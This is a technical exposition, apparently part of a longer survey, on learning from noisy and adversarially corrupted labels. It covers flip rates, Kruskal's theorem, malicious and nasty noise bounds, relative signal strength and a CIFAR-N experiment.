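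For partial labels, a simpler condition is sufficient. The annotator has to include the right label more often than any particular wrong one, by a fixed margin. In the introduction's partial-label example, the margin is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The learner doesn't need to know these numbers, because it can choose the rule whose predictions are least often missing from the annotator's lists. An annotator who always lists C along with B breaks the condition, since this is the merging channel. For ordinary noisy labels, the same condition requires the right label to be more common than each wrong one at every x, and the learner can then treat the labels as clean.

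Two weak sources can complement each other. If one annotator merges B with C and another merges A with B, a learner that receives some labels from each can separate all three classes. But if neither source separates a given pair of labels alone, the learner can't separate that pair by using both, unless it knows how the sources are related.

The learner also needs to know who gave which label. Suppose one annotator is wrong 20% of the time and another, who has misread the form, is wrong 80% of the time. A learner that knows these rates can learn from either annotator's labels. But if equal numbers of their labels are pooled anonymously, the pooled labels are wrong half the time and carry no information. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models did better when given the annotators' identities along with the labels.

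Knowing how two sources are related can let a learner identify a target that neither source would reveal alone. Suppose that two annotators have unknown flip rates and the learner knows only that the first is better by at least some margin. A majority of "ill" labels from one annotator could mean a good annotator and ill patients or a bad annotator and healthy patients. The learner can tell these cases apart by comparing the two annotators, because the better one says "ill" more often than the other when patients are ill and less often when they are healthy. This works even with flip rates of 0.6 and 0.8, where both annotators are wrong most of the time.

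### Unknown flip rates

Usually nobody knows how often the annotators err. Take symmetric flips at an unknown rate σ, and let p be the true share of ill patients among those with a description x. The share of "ill" labels is then

q = σ + (1 − 2σ)p.

Suppose q ranges from a minimum of 0.2 to a maximum of 0.8 across the population. One explanation is that the patients at the two extremes are certainly healthy and certainly ill, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Another is that the labels are always right and the diagnosis is uncertain even at the extremes. Every flip rate σ from 0 to 0.2 fits the same data, with p = (q − σ)/(1 − 2σ), so p is not identifiable.

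This does no harm to yes-or-no predictions under zero-one loss, because symmetric flips never move q across one half. The best prediction is therefore the same under every explanation, so Premise 3 fails and there is no floor.

A floor does appear if the learner has to report the probability itself. Where q is 0.8, the truth may be 1 or 0.8, so even the best compromise, 0.9, is off by 0.1. A floor can also appear when a decision has unequal losses. With the earlier losses of 5 for an untreated illness and 1 for a needless treatment, treatment is worthwhile if the probability of illness is above one sixth. Where q is 0.2, the truth may be 0, in which case the patient should not be treated, or 0.2, in which case the patient should be. The learner gets the best guarantee by treating one in six such patients at random, which loses one sixth of a unit per patient compared with the right policy,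 whichever explanation is true.

If the flip rates may differ between the classes, excess risk can have a floor even for yes-or-no predictions. Let e₁ be the probability that an ill patient is labelled "well", and e₀ the probability that a healthy patient is labelled "ill". Suppose that 40% of the labels in some group are "ill", and that no group has more than 60%. If the labels are always right (e₁ = e₀ = 0), 40% of the group are ill and the best prediction is "well". If annotators miss 40% of illnesses but make no other errors (e₁ = 0.4, e₀ = 0), two thirds of the group are ill and the best prediction is "ill". The wrong prediction has an excess risk of 0.2 in the first case and one third in the second. So ρ is 0.2, and every learner has an excess risk of at least 0.1 on this group in one of the two cases.

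An anchor point is an example whose true label is certain. If an expert identifies a group of patients who are definitely ill, the share of "well" labels in that group is e₁. Similarly, the share of "ill" labels in a definitely healthy group is e₀. The learner may not need to know which examples are anchor points. As long as e₀ + e₁ is below 1, the share of "ill" labels rises with p, so its highest value is 1 − e₁ and its lowest is e₀. In the example with q between 0.2 and 0.8, a learner that assumes both classes have anchor points concludes that both flip rates are 0.2.

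Scott, Blanchard and Handy proposed a weaker condition, mutual irreducibility, in 2013, and Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) develop it in the longer version of *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. Under this condition, mixing a positive share of the healthy patients' distribution of x with some other distribution can never reproduce the ill patients' distribution, and the same holds with the two classes swapped. In terms of densities, the ratio between the two classes must come arbitrarily close to zero and also grow without limit. The examples may then approach certainty without ever reaching it.

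Two normal distributions with equal variances and different means are mutually irreducible. If the variances differ, the wider distribution can always be written as a mixture that includes the narrower one. Suppose a blood value has a standard deviation of 1 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, with means 2 units apart. The healthy distribution can then make up as much as 26% of the ill one. A learner that assumed mutual irreducibility would estimate that 26% of the "ill" labels were wrong, even if none were. With means 6 units apart, the share falls to 0.1%.

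Blanchard and colleagues prove that mutual irreducibility identifies the noise if the shares of wrong labels among the "ill" labels and among the "well" labels add up to less than 1. They apply this to telling neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. Nobody can collect a pure sample of neutron pulses, because the fission events that release neutrons also release gamma rays, and up to about half of the pulses in a "neutron" sample may come from gamma rays.

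They also show that any two different observed distributions, one for each recorded class, have exactly one explanation that meets both conditions. This explanation has the most label noise and the greatest difference between the true classes. So no data can refute mutual irreducibility. In the example with q between 0.2 and 0.8, this assumption selects the explanation in which diagnoses are certain and 20% of labels are flipped, whether or not that is true. If the diagnoses are really uncertain, the learner's probabilities will be too extreme.

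Blanchard and colleagues prove that choosing this explanation is the only rule that works for all pairs of observed distributions, treats the two classes alike, varies continuously with the amount of noise and recovers the same classes after a little more noise. That is a good reason to adopt the rule as a convention, but the flip rates it gives may still be wrong. Someone who knows the shapes of the distributions, for example that both are normal, doesn't need the rule.

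Even where mutual irreducibility holds, the learner may need a very large sample. Blanchard and colleagues give an estimate that converges to the right noise level for all distributions, but no estimator can do so at a fixed rate for all of them. If each class has a region containing no examples of the other, which amounts to having anchor points, the error of their estimate falls roughly as √(log n / n), where n is the number of examples.

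### When three annotators are enough

Another way to learn the channel is to have several people label the same patient. The classical tool is Joseph Kruskal's 1970s theorem about breaking up three-way tables of numbers, which Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) apply to noisy labels in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. Their result covers a group of patients with the same description x, and the channel may differ between groups. If the labels are independent given the true diagnosis and all come from the same informative channel, three labels per patient are necessary and sufficient to identify the channel and the share of ill patients. A channel is informative here if its matrix has full rank, which for two classes means that e₀ + e₁ isn't 1.

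Counting shows why two labels aren't enough. There are three unknowns, namely e₀, e₁ and the share p of ill patients. With two labels per patient, the data provide only two independent numbers, such as the share of patients with two "ill" labels and the share with one. A third label adds a third number. Here are two problems that two labels cannot tell apart:

| | Problem P | Problem Q |
|---|---|---|
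| True share of ill patients | 80% | 20% |
| "Ill" labels among ill patients | 60% | 90% |
| "Ill" labels among healthy patients | 10% | 40% |
| Two labels: both "ill" / one / none | 29% / 42% / 29% | 29% / 42% / 29% |
| Three labels: all "ill" / two / one / none | 17.3% / 35.1% / 27.9% / 19.7% | 19.7% / 27.9% / 35.1% / 17.3% |

The best prediction for this group is "ill" in problem P and "well" in problem Q, and the wrong prediction has an excess risk of 0.6. With two labels per patient, every learner therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.3 on one of the problems, however many patients it sees. With three labels per patient, about 300 patients are enough to tell the problems apart with 95% confidence. The third label makes premise 2 false, although it comes from the same kind of annotator as the other two.

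Kruskal's theorem covers any number K of classes and annotators of different quality. The Kruskal rank of a channel matrix is the largest number r such that any r of its columns are linearly independent. With three annotators, all the model's parameters are identifiable, up to a renaming of the classes, if the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K + 2. The ranks of three full-rank channels add up to 3K, which is enough for any K of 2 or more. The merging channel has two equal columns and hence a Kruskal rank of 1, so three annotators with this channel have a total of only 3, while the condition for three classes requires 8.

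The theorem has further premises, and each of them can fail:

- The labels have to be independent given the truth. An annotator who copies a colleague adds nothing, and two who make the same mistakes because the same cases mislead them add less than the theorem assumes.
- The names of the classes have to come from elsewhere. Swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout an explanation leaves the data unchanged, so the learner also has to know, for example, that e₀ + e₁ is below 1.
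- Every class has to occur in the group. Suppose that 80% of labels are "ill", independently of one another. All the patients may be ill, with annotators who miss 20% of illnesses. Or all may be healthy, with annotators who call 80% of healthy patients ill and would miss 10% of illnesses. Both channels are informative, and no number of labels distinguishes them.

The last failure occurs exactly at anchor points. A learner can use these points to identify the channel when it is the same for everyone and the learner knows which class the points belong to. But if a group contains only one class, the learner can't tell from that group how annotators treat the other class.

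Most datasets have only one label per example. Liu and colleagues explain that some methods use the labels of an example's two nearest neighbours in place of repeated labels. This assumes that all three examples share the same true label and the same channel. In an experiment they cite, more than 99% of examples shared a true label with both neighbours when the similarity measure was learned using clean labels, which someone with only noisy labels can't do. With a measure learned from noisy labels, the figure was mostly around 80% or higher.

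Other recorded facts about an example can also replace extra annotators. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) considers examples with several labels, such as a photograph tagged for both "beach" and "sea". The noisy tags for two other categories can help identify the channel for "beach" if they are informative about the true "beach" label and independent of each other given that label. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) extends the theorem to annotators who each give only partial labels. It divides the annotators into three groups and treats each group's answers as one joint label. The theorem then requires full Kruskal rank for two groups and a Kruskal rank of at least 2 for the third.

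### Errors chosen by an adversary

So far the channel has been fixed, even if unknown. An adversary can instead choose the errors after seeing the target, so the learner has to handle every combination of target and corruption strategy. The learner's error then has a floor whenever the adversary can make two targets produce the same observations.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a model that Valiant had proposed in 1985. Each example is clean with probability 1 − η. With probability η, the adversary replaces it with any x and any label. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of examples and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li call their proof technique the method of induced distributions, and for yes-or-no rules it amounts to the following:

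1. Take two rules, f and g, that disagree at one point x* and agree at another. Let x* have probability ε, and give the rest of the probability to the point where they agree. The rule f answers "yes" at x*, and g answers "no".
2. If f is true, the adversary uses all its turns to insert x* with the label "no". The learner then sees x* with "yes" at a rate of (1 − η)ε and with "no" at a rate of η.
3. If g is true, the adversary inserts x* with the label "yes", and the two rates change places.
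4. The two problems look the same if (1 − η)ε = η, which means ε = η/(1 − η).

A predictor that gives one fixed answer at x* has an error of ε under f or under g. With 10% corruption, ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 11.1%. A learner that chose its answer by coin toss would have half this error in expectation. But for one of the two rules, its error would still be 11.1% at least half the time, and the standard definition of learning requires a low error with high probability.

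A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements comes arbitrarily close to this limit. In a large sample, the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction of about η of the examples. A rule with a true risk of ε disagrees with at least about (1 − η)ε of them, even if the adversary's examples all agree with it. The learner can therefore pick that rule only if ε is at most about η/(1 − η).

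The number of examples needed also grows sharply close to the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a 1996 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and others, this method needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, where d is the VC dimension and Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η is the distance to the limit. For an error ε of 12% and a corruption rate η of 10%, that is about 2,350·d, up to a constant factor.

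*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced nasty noise, a model with a stronger adversary that sees the entire clean sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, up to a share of about η. This raises the limit for fixed answers to 2η, or 20% at a corruption rate of 10%. Suppose x* has probability 2η and the adversary reverses the label on half of its appearances. Then x* is labelled "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, whichever rule is true. A malicious adversary can't do this because chance decides which examples it may replace. It can add wrong labels at x* but can't target the correct ones for removal.

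The attack changes only labels, and only 10% of them. Random flips at the same rate would not impose a minimum error. The adversary does much more damage because it concentrates its flips, with a flip rate of one half at x* and zero everywhere else. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) points out that the rule with the fewest disagreements has an error of only about η when measured against the corrupted labels. The limit of 2η applies to its error against the true labels.

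All these limits assume that the predictor gives one fixed answer at each x. A predictor that answers "yes" at x* with probability one half has an error of ε/2 under both rules, so it weakens premise 3. Kearns and Li remark that their results carry over to randomised predictors, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that randomising lowers the malicious-noise limit. With a sample of reasonable size, they got the error down to 6/7 of η/(1 − η). Blanc's algorithm reaches the best possible error, one half of η/(1 − η), with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

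Randomising does not always halve the limit for nasty noise, where the adversary can misrepresent how common each kind of example is, as well as its label. Blanc proves that the lowest achievable error is 3η/2 if the learner doesn't know how often each x occurs, and η if it does. A large enough sample of trustworthy unlabelled examples is also enough to lower the limit to η, whereas more of the corrupted labelled data doesn't lower it.

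| Errors at a rate of 10% | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, true rule in the class | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of x unknown | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of x known | 20% | 10% |
| Adversary changes labels only | 20% | 10% |

The fixed-answer limits depend on a single point having high probability. Blanc shows that if no individual x is common, tossing the coins once for each x and keeping the results gives a predictor with fixed answers and nearly the same error as the randomised one.

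With unlimited computing time, the malicious and nasty limits differ by no more than a constant factor at low corruption rates. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the same is true of polynomial-time algorithms that have to work for every distribution of x. They convert any efficient learner with an error of ε under malicious noise into one with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. For ε = η/(1 − η), this comes to 2η, the limit for fixed answers.

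If the algorithm has to work for only one distribution, the noise rates that efficient algorithms can tolerate under the two models can differ by any factor. Assuming that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, Blanc and colleagues construct, for any ratio r, a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no efficient algorithm gets even 51% of its answers right under nasty noise at rate η/r. This is a limit on computing time rather than an error floor, since a slow search through all the rules would still succeed.

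The efficient algorithm in this construction looks for contradictions. If the same x appears with both labels, the malicious adversary must have inserted at least one of them, which reveals part of its strategy. The gap nearly disappears for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs. If such an algorithm efficiently tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it can be converted into an efficient algorithm that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

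## Errors that depend on the example

An adversary does the most damage by concentrating its errors on a few examples. Ordinary annotators also concentrate their errors, because they err more often on hard cases. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of a blurred image, which people mislabel more often than a clear one. They also cite a statistical test by Chen and colleagues (2021) that gave evidence against a fixed flip rate for each class in real datasets. Different annotators tend to find the same cases hard. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, expect that if one crowd of workers usually answers a question correctly, other crowds will find it easier too.

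When errors cluster, the average flip rate is a poor guide to how well a learner can do. Suppose symptoms determine the diagnosis, 10% of patients have atypical symptoms, and 10% of all records give the wrong diagnosis. A learner takes a majority vote over the records of patients who share one particular set of atypical symptoms. The last column gives the number of these records the learner needs for its vote to be right at least 95% of the time.

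| Flip rate, typical patients | Flip rate, atypical patients | Overall flip rate | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 3 |
| 6% | 46% | 10% | About 420 |
| 4% | 64% | 10% | No number is enough |

Based on the overall rate of 10%, we would expect a sample-size penalty of about 1.6 in every row, but this is the right order of magnitude only in the first. In the third row, most records of atypical patients are wrong, so the vote gives the wrong diagnosis for them, and a learner that trusts the records is wrong about 10% of all patients.

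### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the damage separately at each description x. Write pᵢ for the probability that the true label at x is class i, and qᵢ for the probability that the recorded label is class i. The relative signal strength at x is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

(maxᵢ qᵢ − qⱼ) / (maxᵢ pᵢ − pⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. The denominator is the lead of the most likely true class over class j, and the numerator is the lead of the most common recorded label over j.

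In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the true label is certain to be the second of three classes, and annotators record the three classes 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The second class truly leads each of the others by 1 in probability. In the recorded labels, it leads the first class by 0.3 and the third by 0.5, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. The relative signal strength would be 0 if the annotators always recorded the third class.

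Another example shows why a general-purpose distance between distributions can't replace relative signal strength. The true probabilities of three classes are 5%, 70% and 25%. One set of annotators records the classes 25%, 70% and 5% of the time, and another set records them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. The second set is much closer to the truth in KL divergence, at 0.03 compared with 0.32. But its relative signal strength is 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67, slightly below the first set's 0.45/0.65 ≈ 0.69. The first set swaps the probabilities of the two unlikely classes, which hardly matters when the goal is only to find the most likely class.

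With a yes-or-no target, let p be the true share of ill patients at x and q the share of "ill" labels. The relative signal strength is then a ratio of margins, that is, of distances from one half:

(q − ½) / (p − ½),

or zero if p and q lie on opposite sides of one half. If annotators flip both diagnoses at the same rate σ(x), the ratio is 1 − 2σ(x). In the table of atypical patients it is 0.8, then 0.08, then 0. As long as σ(x) stays below one half everywhere, the best prediction is the same for recorded and true labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that any algorithm that is consistent for the recorded labels is then consistent for the true ones.

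This changes when the errors depend on the diagnosis as well. Suppose that annotators miss 30% of illnesses and make no other errors.

| Truly ill (p) | Labelled "ill" (q) | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 42% | 0 |
| 40% | 28% | 2.2 |

Every group in which between 50% and about 71% of patients are ill has a signal strength of zero, because most of its labels are "well". In the last row, the signal is stronger than it would be with correct labels, because the missed illnesses make it easier to see that "well" is the better prediction.

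A signal strength above 1 doesn't contradict the rule that noise can't lower the minimax risk, because that rule assumes a fixed channel, which anyone who knows it can apply to clean labels. Here the channel may depend on the answer. Suppose an expert always records the more probable diagnosis instead of the actual one. Where 60% of patients are ill, the expert records "ill" every time and the signal strength is 5. A single such label gives the best prediction, but nobody could produce it from one patient's true diagnosis without already knowing which diagnosis is more common.

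### A floor and a slower rate

Zhu and colleagues consider every problem with K classes in which the relative signal strength exceeds κ for at least a share 1 − ε of examples. For any learner that sees n noisy labels and no clean ones, the worst-case expected excess risk in this family is at least

((K − 1)/K)·ε + a term of order (1/κ)·√(1/n).

The first term is an error floor, which comes from the examples with a weak or misleading signal. The second shrinks with more data but is 1/κ times as large as for clean labels, which amounts to a sample-size penalty of 1/κ². For symmetric flips at a fixed rate, ε is 0 and κ is essentially 1 − 2σ, so this is the familiar penalty. The proof builds a hard problem from two parts:

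1. Give one description x₀ the probability ε, and let annotators record class 1 there whatever the truth is. The true class at x₀ may be any of the K classes. The learner's sample looks the same in every case, so averaged over the K cases its prediction is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. This is the two-target argument with K targets.
2. Spread some of the remaining probability over V − 1 other descriptions. At each of them, the recorded labels favour one of two classes by a small margin c, and the true labels favour the same class by the margin c/κ.
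3. Choose c of order √(V/n). The learner then sees too few labels at each description to be confident which class is ahead, and a wrong choice costs 2c/κ. The loss from these descriptions is of order (1/κ)·√(V/n).
4. The truth at x₀ is independent of the truth elsewhere, so the two losses add up.

V has to stay fixed as n grows, or the second term would stop shrinking, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. The proof also needs a small repair when κ is below 1, which is the usual case. It places the leftover probability on one more description, where the true label's stated probability, ½ + 1/(2κ), is more than 1 for such κ. Making both labels certain at this description fixes this, and the bound holds once n is large enough for c/κ to be at most ½.

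Suppose, for example, that 4% of patients have symptoms for which every record is "well", whether the right prediction is "ill" or "well". The other 96% share one description. Either 55% or 45% of them are ill, and 51% or 49% of their labels, respectively, are "ill", so κ is 0.2. The 4% contribute at least 2% (half of 4%) to the worst-case excess risk. With up to about 650 labels in total, Le Cam's argument adds 1.2% (96% of 1.25%) for the other patients, which brings the total to 3.2%. With 100 times as many labels, the hardest gap for the learner is a tenth as wide, and the contribution from the 96% falls to 0.12%. The total is then 2.12%, and it never falls below 2%, however many labels there are.

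In this construction the floor comes only from x₀, where the records carry no information about the truth. Examples whose signal strength lies between zero and κ also count towards ε, but a learner can get them right with enough data. For example, the atypical patients with a flip rate of 46% count towards ε if κ is 0.1 but not if κ is 0.05.

### Training that ignores the noise

The simplest response to noisy labels is to treat them as clean and pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk of this method is at most

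ε + a term of order (1/κ)·√(V/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where V is now the Natarajan dimension of the model class, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes. On the examples with a weak signal, the method can lose at most ε. Elsewhere, a prediction that is worse than the best one by some amount on the true labels is worse by more than κ times that amount on the recorded labels. A learner that does nearly as well as possible on the recorded labels is therefore close to the best on the true ones.

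The two floors differ only by the factor (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.5 for two. Zhu and colleagues explain that a learner that knew where the signal was weak could close this gap by guessing at random there. The second terms depend on κ and n in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. With V = 11, two classes, κ = 0.1 and 100,000 labels, the second term is above 4 in the upper bound, although a risk can't exceed 1, and a few thousandths of a percent in the lower bound. Neither term is useful for planning how much data to collect.

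If signal strengths come arbitrarily close to zero, no single κ is right for every sample size. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analyse the case where, for every κ, at most a fraction ε + Cκ^α of examples have signal strength κ or less. The excess risk of ignoring the noise is then at most ε plus a term of order n^(−α/(2+2α)), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1, the term is of order n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4. ε can be exactly the share of examples on which the recorded labels favour a wrong class.

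All these upper bounds assume that the best rule for the noisy labels belongs to the model class. This is a stronger demand than containing the best rule for the true labels. Suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the true label is "yes" above 0.5, and that the learner chooses among thresholds. Annotators are always right, except that they record "no" between 0.6 and 0.9. No threshold fits these records. The one with the fewest disagreements is 0.9, which is wrong about the records only between 0.5 and 0.6. Measured against the truth it is wrong on 40% of examples, more than the 30% on which the annotators err. If they erred only between 0.7 and 0.8, the learner would pick 0.5 and make no mistakes at all. A restricted class can thus make misleading labels more harmful or less so. (Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too long to compute, which is a separate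 difficulty.)

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no learning rule can do much better than ignoring the noise in this minimax sense. The worst case is taken over every channel that meets the conditions on ε and κ, but a learner with more information about the noise can rule out some of those channels. With the annotators who miss 30% of illnesses, a group with 60% ill patients has 42% "ill" labels. A learner that ignores the noise predicts "well" for this group at any sample size, with an excess risk of 0.2. A learner given the miss rate can calculate that 0.42/0.7 = 60% are ill and predict "ill". Similarly, for the atypical patients with a flip rate of 64%, a learner given the information that most of their records are wrong can reverse the majority vote. The corrected losses of van Rooyen and Williamson use this kind of information, so the minimax result doesn't apply to them.

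### Bounds stated in flip rates

Im and Grigas reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, using a single number ρ. It is the largest value that the two flip rates at any x can add up to. They prove that every learner has an expected excess risk of at least ρ/16 on some yes-or-no problem, even if both classes have anchor points. Their construction has three descriptions, a, b and c. All patients at a are ill and all patients at c are healthy, so the learner can find the flip rates there. At b, for ρ = 0.4, there are two possibilities:

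- 62.5% of patients are ill, and annotators miss 20% of illnesses.
- 37.5% of patients are ill, and annotators label 20% of healthy patients "ill".

Half the labels at b are "ill" in both cases, and the wrong prediction has an excess risk of 0.25. The anchor points don't help, because the flip rates at b can't be inferred from those at a and c.

The damage can be much greater than ρ/16, or 2.5%. If the annotators' error rate at b is the full 40% that ρ allows, the same labels are consistent with a true share of ill patients of either 83.3% or 16.7%. The wrong prediction then has an excess risk of two thirds. When nearly all patients are at b, the two-target argument gives a floor of almost one third.

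For training that ignores the noise, Im and Grigas prove an upper bound of 3ρ under zero-one loss, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They compare with the best rule in the learner's own class, so the best noisy-label rule doesn't need to belong to that class. They call the method optimal because the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to ρ, although the constants differ by a factor of 48. At ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because zero-one loss never exceeds 1. A bound in terms of ρ also doesn't separate harmless errors from harmful ones. For example, symmetric flips at a rate of 0.2 also have ρ = 0.4, but their relative signal strength is 0.6 everywhere and they leave no floor.

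Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, had asked when the noise leaves the best prediction unchanged at every x, which is the case ε = 0. Let e₁ and e₀ again be the flip rates for ill and healthy patients, now allowed to vary with x. If they add up to less than 1, the condition is

(e₁ − e₀) / ((2p − 1)(1 − e₀ − e₁)) < 1.

The condition restricts the difference between the two flip rates most tightly where p is close to one half. If the left-hand side is at most a < 1 everywhere, and e₀ + e₁ is at most s < 1, then any classifier's excess risk on the true labels is at most its excess risk on the noisy labels divided by (1 − s)(1 − a). This divisor is a lower bound on relative signal strength, which equals (1 − e₀ − e₁) times (1 − the left-hand side). Zhu and colleagues' result extends the argument to problems where the condition fails for some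 examples.

Cannings and colleagues also prove that noisy labels sometimes improve the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k most similar training examples. An algorithm can gain from noise if it doesn't make the best use of clean labels.

### An experiment with human labels

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-N, a benchmark in which people relabelled the small photographs of CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. The benchmark has a set of labels from each round, a combined set, and a "worst" set. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three people gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong.

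A large network trained directly on such labels tends to memorise the errors. Zhu and colleagues instead used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, unchanged to turn each photograph into numeric features. They fitted a linear classifier (logistic regression) to these features and the noisy labels, and chose its settings by cross-validation on noisy labels. The table compares the classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled test images with that of ProMix, the strongest of the four competing methods on every set.

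| Training labels | Linear classifier, noise ignored | ProMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 99.25% | – |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 98.69% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10, single annotators | 98.65–98.80% | 97.39–97.55% |
| CIFAR-10, "worst" | 95.71% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 92.85% | – |
| CIFAR-100, human | 83.17% | 73.79% |

The results confirm that the overall flip rate poorly predicts accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones chosen at random, accuracy fell only from 99.25% to 99.10%. The human errors in the "worst" set, at almost the same rate, reduced it to 95.71%. Artificial errors that depended on the image reduced it to 93.35% at a 40% rate and to 74.67% at 50%.

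The experiment is weaker evidence for ignoring noise in itself, because much of the advantage over ProMix comes from the features. The same linear method scored 87.84% on the "worst" labels and 57.95% on CIFAR-100, well below ProMix, when it used features from a smaller network trained on the CIFAR images without labels. Plain training was also not always the best choice for the DINOv2 features. The sigmoid loss, which is designed to resist noise, raised accuracy on the "worst" labels to 96.66%, though it did slightly worse than plain training on CIFAR-100. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller DINOv2 network on the "worst" labels, instead of only fitting a classifier on top of it, accuracy dropped from 91.14% to 67.42%.

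None of this tests the lower bound, because one dataset can't confirm or refute a minimax claim. The upper bound doesn't strictly apply, since logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of disagreements.

Zhu and colleagues estimated ε for the "worst" labels. They trained one linear classifier on clean labels and another on noisy ones, used their outputs as estimates of the true and recorded probabilities, and conjectured that ε is at most 4%. With ten classes and ε at that limit, the floor would be between 3.6% and 4%, close to the observed loss of 3.5 percentage points. This agreement is nearly automatic, because two classifiers whose accuracy differs by 3.5 points must give different answers on at least 3.5% of the images. The estimate does show that 40% of labels can be wrong while the most common label is right for nearly every kind of image.

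### What clean labels add

Cai and Wei calculate how far a few clean labels help a learner that already has many noisy ones. They assume that p and q always lie on the same side of one half, so there is no floor, and that

|q − ½| ≥ C·|p − ½|^γ

for some constants C and γ. For symmetric flips at a fixed rate, γ is 1. A larger γ allows the noise to be worse where the diagnosis is less certain. For example, if annotators flip labels at a rate of ½ − |p − ½|, they err 10% of the time where 90% of patients are ill, and 40% of the time where 60% are. In this case γ is 2.

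With n noisy and m clean labels, the minimax excess risk is of order

(n^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d)) + m)^(−β(1 + α)/(2β + d)).

Here d is the number of measurements that describe each example, β (at most 1) measures how smoothly p varies with those measurements, and α is larger when fewer examples have p close to one half. The first term inside the bracket is, up to a constant factor, the number of clean labels equivalent to the noisy ones.

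When β = 1 and γ = 2, the exponent of n is 4/6, or two thirds, so 1,000 noisy labels are worth about 100 clean ones, and 1,000,000 are worth about 10,000. The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label rises from 10 to 100 as the dataset grows, because larger samples let the learner settle the easy cases, and the remaining ones are those on which annotators do little better than chance. When γ = 1, the exponent is 1 and this number stays constant. For symmetric flips it is about 1/(1 − 2σ)², as derived earlier from KL divergence. When γ is below 1, as for the expert who records the more probable diagnosis, a noisy label is worth more than a clean one.

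If the learner in this example already has 1,000,000 noisy labels, another 1,000 clean ones raise the effective sample only from about 10,000 to 11,000. Raising it to 100,000 would take about 90,000 clean labels and, for α = 1, would cut the excess risk by a factor of about 3. Cai and Wei also give a nearest-neighbour method that achieves the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors and does not require α, β or γ as inputs.

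This exchange rate doesn't apply where most labels are wrong, because Cai and Wei's assumption about p and q fails there. But a few clean labels may remove the resulting floor. Suppose an expert rechecks 100 records of the atypical patients in the example, whose flip rate is 64%. With a probability above 99%, the expert will find that more than half of the labels are wrong. If the learner can assume that the flip rate is similar for all atypical patients, it can then reverse its majority votes for the whole group and use all its noisy records. Without that assumption, it needs clean labels for each set of atypical symptoms.

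## Which limits hold for every model class

Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on the same "worst" set of human labels and got accuracies from 67% to 97%, depending on the network, the features and the loss. An error that persists under one method may therefore come from the method rather than the labels. To tell which, we need to know which learners a lower bound covers.

### Four kinds of lower bound

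| Who the bound covers | Example | Does a larger model help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every learner | Worst-case error of one half for the merging channel | No | Other feedback, or knowledge that rules out one of the problems |
| Every learner, when the target comes from a class of VC dimension d | At least about d/((1 − 2σ)²ε) labels under random flips | No | Knowledge that the target is simpler |
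| One combination of loss, algorithm and model class | Boosters that get half of a tiny dataset wrong | Often | Another loss or algorithm |
| Every learner with limited computing time | Noisy parity, halfspaces under Massart noise | No, if training must stay fast | More time, easier data, or labels with a different kind of noise |

The two-target argument belongs in the top row because it applies to any model, from a threshold rule to the largest neural network. Some recent papers claim that an error floor holds for every model class. Proving that claim requires a bound of this form.

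In the row below, d measures the set of possible targets, not the learner's model. If the target can be any threshold on a line, d is 1, whether the learner fits a threshold or a network with a billion weights. The bound still applies to the network, which may well need more labels than the threshold learner, because upper bounds such as Zhu and colleagues' grow with the dimension of the learner's class.

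Bounds on computing time cover every model, but a learner that searches for long enough may still succeed. Some of these bounds apply only to learners that must return a rule from the target's own class, so they may not hold for a larger model. The hardness results below for noisy parity and Massart noise don't have this restriction.

### Four examples that defeat a booster

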